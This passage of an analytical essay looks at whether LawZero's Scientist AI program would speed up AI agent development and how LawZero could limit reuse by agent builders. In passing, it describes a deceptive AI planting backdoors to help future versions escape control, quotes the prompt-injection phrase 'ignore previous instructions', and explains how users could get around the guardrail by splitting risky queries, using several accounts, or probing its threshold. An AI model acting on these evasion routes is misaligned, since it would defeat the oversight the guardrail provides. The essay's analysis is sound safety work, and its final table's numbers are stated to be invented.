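In the small-effect case, if easier testing raises the chance of adoption from 0.5 to 0.9 while the head start shrinks from 18 months to six, the expected gain falls from four days to about two and a half. The gain is likely to fall whenever automation greatly speeds up research, because the chance of adoption cannot go above 1, while the head start can shrink almost to nothing.

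Faster research, however, shortens the wait only if companies are exploring the right approach. If competition keeps them making small changes to their current methods, their AI systems may just make those changes faster. A threefold speed-up would not produce a predictor trained on facts and communication acts if nobody would have tried to build one. This possibility is the strongest argument for a long head start, though it applies better to the training principle as a whole than to its parts, because agent builders already work on most of the parts.

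Automated research may also carry over LawZero's capability gains more easily than its safety gains. The METR results mostly concern tasks with clear answers. Testing whether a new objective raises scores on a coding benchmark is such a task, and an automated system can run the test and keep whatever works. Checking whether the resulting model is honest in untested situations is much harder. A company could therefore adopt the parts that improve its agents and drop the requirements that were the reason for the design, such as consequence invariance.

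All this could soon matter less if progress keeps accelerating. Cotra writes that naively extending the trend leads to superintelligence within a year, and METR observed no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. In an amended securities filing of November 10, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, based on what it expects from future models. LawZero plans its first products for 2027, so on the shortest of these timelines its methods would have almost no time to speed up agent development, and its guardrail would have little time to help.

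### The predictor as a research tool

A finished Scientist AI could speed up the development of agents even if no company copied its methods. The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues lists three main uses for the system: general science, guardrails, and research to help people build superintelligent AI more safely. A tool that is good at AI research would be just as useful to people building ordinary agents.

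The most direct use of a predictor would be choosing experiments. If a company has 100 possible changes to its training method and five of them would help, testing 80 in random order would find four of the five on average. If a predictor ranks the changes well enough to put four of the good ones in the top 20, the company needs only 20 experiments to find them, so it gets four times as much from the same computing power. In Cotra's simple model, where progress on methods depends on the square root of experiment compute, this would double the pace of progress.

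But companies' researchers and models already predict which ideas will work, so LawZero's predictor should be compared with them rather than with random testing. If a company's own system would have put the same four changes in its top 25, LawZero's predictor saves five experiments. Methods then improve about 12% faster, and overall progress is about 6% faster if methods account for half of it. This estimate is close to the figure in the small-effect case, and it assumes that the predictor is better than the best in-house systems.

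A probabilistic world model may not predict what works in AI training better than the leading companies already do. They have records of their own failed and successful training runs, which they rarely publish, and a model trained without those records would have less information about what works at scale. A company could supply them, but it would have to trust an outside system with some of its most valuable secrets or run its own copy. The model would help weaker developers more, which would add competitors without necessarily advancing the state of the art.

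Bengio argues that an honest predictor would be a safer research assistant than an agent with hidden goals. He told 80,000 Hours that companies plan to have AI design code and algorithms too complicated for people to read in full, and that a deceptive system could plant backdoors that help future versions of itself escape control. If companies will automate AI research anyway, replacing untrustworthy systems with trustworthy ones could reduce the danger even if it made progress slightly faster.

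However, the argument depends on the predictor replacing agents. A company could keep its agents to write the code and add the predictor to choose the experiments, which would make research faster and leave the risk of backdoors in place. It would also be hard to make the predictor useful only to safety researchers, because an agent company asking whether a change to the training data will raise a model's score on long tasks would get the same probability as a safety researcher.

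### What the program draws away from agents

So far, the estimate includes only what LawZero's research would add to agent development. The program could also slow that development by taking people, money, computing power or customers away from agent developers.

Bengio is openly trying to recruit people. His letter of October 2026 asks employees who put safety first to leave the leading companies, and says that LawZero and similar groups lack time and people. LawZero had roughly 40 staff in July and plans to grow well beyond that. *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, spoke of a fundraising campaign to expand it to more than 200.

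If 100 researchers left a hypothetical group of companies that employed 5,000, the companies would lose 2% of their research labor. In Cotra's model, methods would then improve about 1% more slowly and overall progress would slow by about 0.5%. Over three years, that would delay agents by five or six days, slightly more than the gain in the small-effect case.

The real delay would probably be shorter. The companies can hire replacements, and a letter about safety will appeal more to people who already work on safety than to those who make agents more capable. If the safety researchers left, the companies might move just as fast with less caution. There seems to be no public count of how many people have moved to LawZero from agent companies, so the letter is evidence only of what Bengio wants to happen.

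People can also move in the other direction. Bengio addressed the letter to researchers he trained or who learned from his work, and many of them evidently went on to the companies he now asks them to leave. Some of the people LawZero trains could also join those companies.

LawZero's funding is less likely to have been diverted from agent development. Governments provided most of it, and according to Riehl, Solomon described Canada's share as an investment in the country's own AI capacity. Without LawZero, Canada might have spent some of that money on other AI companies, including ones that build agents, but the sum is too small compared with private investment to make much difference. This could change if LawZero raises the billions it wants from investors or companies that would otherwise have funded agents.

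Computing power could matter more. Wiblin suggested that using a Scientist AI to monitor an equally capable agent would roughly double the compute needed, because a company would have to build two models. Bengio agreed, but said a guardrail specialized in predicting harm would need less. If a company with a fixed amount of compute gave a tenth of it to a guardrail, and effective compute grows tenfold a year as in the earlier example, its agents would arrive about 17 days later. If it gave half, they would arrive more than three and a half months later, which would cancel most of the gain in the large-effect case. A company in a close race is unlikely to accept such a delay unless a law requires it, and it might buy more processors instead.

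Demand is the hardest part to estimate. A hospital that wants to know which of two treatments is more likely to work, or an insurer pricing a risk, could use a predictor instead of an agent. Each such customer would leave agent companies with a little less revenue, but the guardrail could also bring those companies new customers. No Scientist AI is on the market yet, so there are no sales figures to show whether customers would buy one instead of an agent or alongside one.

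## Ways to limit reuse by agent builders

LawZero can limit what agent builders gain from its work by how it designs its system, what terms of access it sets, and what it chooses to publish. Design limits apply only to LawZero's own system. Access limits work as long as LawZero keeps the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained network) to itself. Withholding methods could limit reuse more, but it would also work against LawZero's plan for companies to adopt them.

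### Limits built into the design

The Predictor is stateless, which makes it harder for a Predictor with hidden goals to carry out a plan over many answers. Statelessness does little to hinder an agent builder, whose scaffold can keep a record between queries.

The guardrail would do little to stop agent builders, because most agents do ordinary work. For example, it would allow a question about whether compressing images will speed up a website, because the question is harmless. LawZero could add "helping to build an agent" to its list of harms, which can include any event the designers can describe in words. But a single answer contributes so little to an agent that it would fall below any sensible threshold for blocking.

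Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that public users should not be able to ask about the behavior of agents. This would block a loop that imitates an agent, but not one that scores actions by their effects, because the questions in the second loop never mention an agent. "Will the site load faster if someone compresses the images?" has the same form as "Will the patient recover if a doctor prescribes this drug?" Blocking both questions would leave a system of little use to scientists.

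A user can spread even a harmful task over many questions. The guardrail evaluates each answer by how much releasing it would raise the odds of harm. Suppose it allows any answer that less than doubles the odds, which start at one in a million. If 20 answers each multiply the odds by 1.9, all 20 pass, and the probability of harm rises to about 27%. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a total risk budget among the answers. If all 20 together may only double the odds, each can raise them by about 3.5%. To enforce such a budget, the scaffold must track what it has already released, and a user with several accounts could still get around it.

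Consequence invariance is a rule for whoever trains the system. One way to follow it, according to Bengio and colleagues, is to split the training objective into two parts. One part is for learning explanations of past data. The other is for learning to forecast the future from those explanations, without letting forecasting errors change the explanations. In code, a standard operation called a stop-gradient prevents such changes, and someone who reimplements the method can leave it out. The design also requires a minimum share of training questions to be about harm, but an agent builder could replace those questions with ones about completing tasks. Either change could invalidate the safety argument, but that may not deter a builder who cares only about performance.

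Building only a narrow predictor of harm would limit reuse more than any other design choice, because the predictor would contain less knowledge useful to an agent. However, it could not do the scientific work that LawZero also wants from its system.

### Limits on access

The table compares three ways of giving people access to a finished predictor.

| Form of access | What an agent builder could do | What LawZero could still control |
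|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Remove the guardrail, retrain the model and query it without limit | Almost nothing once people have copies |
| Hosted service with monitored queries | Score actions until LawZero notices, and save the answers to train another model | Who uses the service, how much and for what |
| Guardrail only | Check an agent's actions for harm | Users and volume, as well as the list of harms and the threshold |

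*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, proposes tiers of release that depend on demonstrated safety, with developers opening a model only if they have credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks. For a general predictor, that evidence would have to cover what people can build from the model, so proof that the model has no goals of its own would not be enough.

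A hosted service has a better chance of detecting agents, because their repeated questions follow a pattern. An agent that compares 20 actions at each of 200 steps sends 4,000 questions. Each group of 20 is identical except for the action, and the next group usually includes the result of the action that scored highest. A limit of 100 questions a day would make this task take 40 days. A chemist screening 10,000 molecules would hit the same limit, so LawZero would need to approve some heavy users individually. Customers would also have to let LawZero see their questions, which a bank or a drug company might refuse to do.

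Guardrail-only access looks like the safest option if customers cannot define harm themselves. If they can, an agent builder can enter "the site does not load in under two seconds on Friday" as a harm. The action with the lowest predicted harm is then the one most likely to achieve the builder's goal, and the builder can use the guardrail as a general predictor. Answering only "allow" or "block" does not prevent this if customers can also change the threshold. They could find a probability to within one percentage point in seven tries by halving the range each time.

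LawZero would therefore have to set the harms and the threshold, or at least approve changes to them. This could conflict with what customers want, since a hospital and a bank worry about different harms. Be Giant describes the goal as giving control of AI to the people who use and deploy it, which suggests that customers will have some say in the harms and the threshold.

Keeping the weights private may also protect less than it seems to. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an early guardrail could come from fine-tuning an existing open-weight model. Anyone can download such a model, so a company that had LawZero's data pipeline and training objective could repeat the fine-tuning. The effectiveness of the access limits therefore depends on what LawZero publishes.

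### What LawZero publishes

LawZero does not appear to have stated a policy on releasing code, methods or weights, and there is none on its research page. In a job advertisement, LawZero says it believes AI should be "cultivated as a global public good", but this belief could justify either open release or careful control.

Bengio gave the clearest indication of LawZero's plans when he told 80,000 Hours that it intended to "put out" its contextualization pipeline in the short term. He used the same phrase for the theory paper, which LawZero then published, so he probably meant a public release. Bengio's publications include *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025), which argues that progress requires openness in research methods and evaluations as well as in weights.

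The program's outputs differ a great deal in how useful they are likely to be to agent builders.

| Output | Likely use to agent builders | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Safety proofs | Low, because they do not make a model more accurate | The theorem and its proof |
| Contextualization | Uncertain, but possibly high for agents that read untrusted text | Requirements, but no completed algorithm |
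| Training objective | High if it improves reasoning as much as Bengio expects | Required properties and a possible structure |
| Inference algorithms | Moderate, since related methods already help to train reasoning models | GFlowNet losses and several variants |
| Trained weights | High for groups without a strong model of their own, and otherwise dependent on quality | Nothing yet, because a full Scientist AI does not exist |

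Contextualization could help agent builders defend against prompt injection, an attack in which a web page or email contains instructions meant for the AI that reads it. An ordinary agent may obey text such as "ignore previous instructions". Bengio and colleagues expect their design to resist this at least partly, because it would record only that a certain source contained those words. They have not tested this, and they note that someone could attack the contextualization step itself. If the defense works, companies could let agents read untrusted text with less risk, which would make the agents easier to sell.

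Withholding the finished pipeline would probably not delay a large company for long. The published requirements already describe which records count as facts and what information to attach to the rest. Bengio said engineers can make these decisions for whole databases, without judging each statement, and Wiblin suggested having language models label who said what. A company could write its own version from this description, although making it work well might take many experiments.

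The results of those experiments may be more useful to a competitor than the code, because they would show whether the approach is worth scaling up. But LawZero cannot keep its best evidence secret and also use it to persuade companies and governments to pay for a full-scale model.

### What to develop first

In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, the principle of slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. The order in which technologies arrive matters even if all of them arrive eventually. For example, a vaccine is far more useful a year before a pandemic than a year after it.

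Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in 2022 and described three kinds of technology that reduce risk. Safety technologies make a risky technology less dangerous, as a containment building does for a nuclear reactor. Defensive technologies protect people from its effects, as vaccines do. Substitutes offer similar benefits at lower risk, as solar panels do when they replace a coal plant.

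A guardrail on an agent is a safety technology, and the proofs are useful mainly for making such systems trustworthy. A predictor that answers a hospital's questions in place of an agent is a substitute. The inference algorithms fit none of these categories because they can strengthen either a safe system or a dangerous one. The principle therefore favors releasing the guardrail and the proofs early, and delaying the release of general improvements to prediction where they can be separated. LawZero's plan to build the guardrail before the agentic version fits this order. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an early guardrail would reduce some risks and allow more time for the more ambitious work.

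The Predictor is harder to classify because its role depends on the customer. A hospital could use it instead of an agent, while a software company could build it into one.

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside gave stricter advice in 2022, urging safety researchers to avoid work that raises general capabilities as a side effect and to look for work that improves safety relative to capability. The proofs, the risk budgets and tests of harmful behavior would meet this standard. Calibration training mostly would too, judging by the experiments described earlier. The training objective would fail if it made models reason better in general, as Bengio hopes it will. The link LawZero sees between accuracy and safety is also a warning sign by this standard.

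The disagreement is about whether a safe design has to be competitive. Bengio argues that companies will not adopt one that puts them behind their rivals. If he is right, researchers who avoid every gain in capability might produce safe systems that nobody uses. But if companies can take the gain without the safety features, Hendrycks and Woodside's advice is better.

This suggests judging each output by how easily an agent builder could separate its benefits from its safety features. With contextualization, a builder gets the protection against prompt injection only by using the safety feature itself, the labeling of sources. A more efficient inference algorithm works just as well in a system with no guardrail, so there is less reason to publish it. But agent builders already have close equivalents of such algorithms, so secrecy would keep only new improvements from them.

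### What secrecy costs

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) write that openness in AI allows independent oversight but can also save adversaries years of work and billions of dollars. They also argue that AI can be partly open. For example, LawZero could publish its proofs and harm tests while keeping its weights private.

Outside checking matters more than usual for the Scientist AI because its safety depends on how developers train it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that consequence-invariant training is difficult to verify from a system's answers alone. Ai2, a nonprofit that releases the Olmo language models, similarly argues in *Who gets to understand AI* that researchers need any AI model's data, code, saved versions and training process to assess safety claims about it.

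The safety theorem also needs testing, and many groups could share the work. Bengio and colleagues propose training many Predictors and looking for dangerous ones among those with similar training error. If 1% were dangerous, a laboratory that trained 20 would have an 18% chance of producing at least one, while 15 such laboratories together would have a 95% chance. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, but finding none would not prove it, because the designers expect the true share to be far below 1%.

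LawZero could instead give selected reviewers private access, as Anthropic did when METR assessed its research. This keeps the method private, but fewer people check it for mistakes, and the public has to trust a report that omits some of the evidence.

Secrecy would also slow down the people LawZero wants to help. A university or small company that wanted to build a safe predictor might be unable to reproduce the method from a list of requirements, while a leading company with far more computing power and AI systems that help with research might succeed. Secrecy would then keep the method from many of the people who could check it without keeping it from agent builders.

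Withholding methods would also leave LawZero alone to decide who can be trusted with them and when the danger has passed. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that any organization can develop groupthink, and that the wish to feel good about their work biases people, "including me". He also argues that no single person, company or government should control very powerful AI. An outside committee with members from several countries could share the decisions about release, but it would have to work quickly to be useful because the field moves so fast.

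### A test for each component

LawZero could replace some of this guesswork with an experiment. It would start with an ordinary agent and a guardrail, add one new component at a time, and measure how much each improves the agent's success at tasks and the guardrail's detection of harmful actions. Every version would get the same total compute for training and use. The version with no new component would use its compute for more ordinary training, so that a component could not look useful just because it came with extra compute.

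The tasks should be ones no version has trained on, such as fixing unfamiliar software or completing work on new websites. The guardrail should block the same share of harmless actions each time, say 2%, because it could otherwise catch more harm simply by blocking more of everything. Some harmful actions should come from agents trained to get past it.

The numbers in this table are invented. The last column shows how much agent use could grow before total harm increased, assuming that agents attempt harmful actions at the same rate and that those actions are equally serious.

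| Component added | Tasks completed | Harmful actions caught | Growth in use that would cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 60% | – |
| Contextualized data | 51% | 72% | 43% |
| Uncertainty estimates | 56% | 75% | 60% |
| New inference algorithm | 57% | 61% | 3% |

With no new component, the guardrail misses 40% of harmful actions. Contextualized data reduces this to 28%, so use could grow by about 43% before total harm returned to its old level. The new inference algorithm reduces the miss rate only from 40% to 39%. If agents normally gain two points a month on these tasks, the algorithm would also give a company that has nothing similar three and a half months of progress.

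Small differences would be hard to measure. If each version attempts a separate set of 1,000 tasks, the margin of error on the difference between two versions is about 4.4 percentage points. The one-point gain from contextualized data could therefore be due to chance, but the gains of six and seven points probably are not. Giving every version the same tasks would usually make the comparison more precise.

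Components can also depend on each other. For example, an inference algorithm might help only when the model has learned from contextualized data. Testing every combination of five components would take 32 versions, but LawZero could learn much of the same from 12: one with no components, one with all five, five with only one component each, and five with one component removed. It should repeat the test at several model sizes, because an advantage can shrink as models grow, as GFlowRL's did in math.

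LawZero could include much of this in work it already plans. Bengio wants to track honesty as fine-tuning continues and to show that capability does not fall. The component test would add agent tasks, and a large rise in capability would be a possible reason for caution.

LawZero would have a strong case for withholding a component that raised task success well above what the best public methods achieve with the same compute, kept that advantage in larger models, and barely improved harm detection. If a public method gave the same gain, secrecy would achieve little. The decision would be harder for a component that improved both task success and harm detection, like the uncertainty estimates in the table. LawZero could first share such a component with guardrail developers who agreed not to use it to train agents, then publish it once the guardrails were in use. If LawZero withheld a component,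 it would have to show the test results to outside reviewers privately, because publishing them would reveal to agent builders what to look for.
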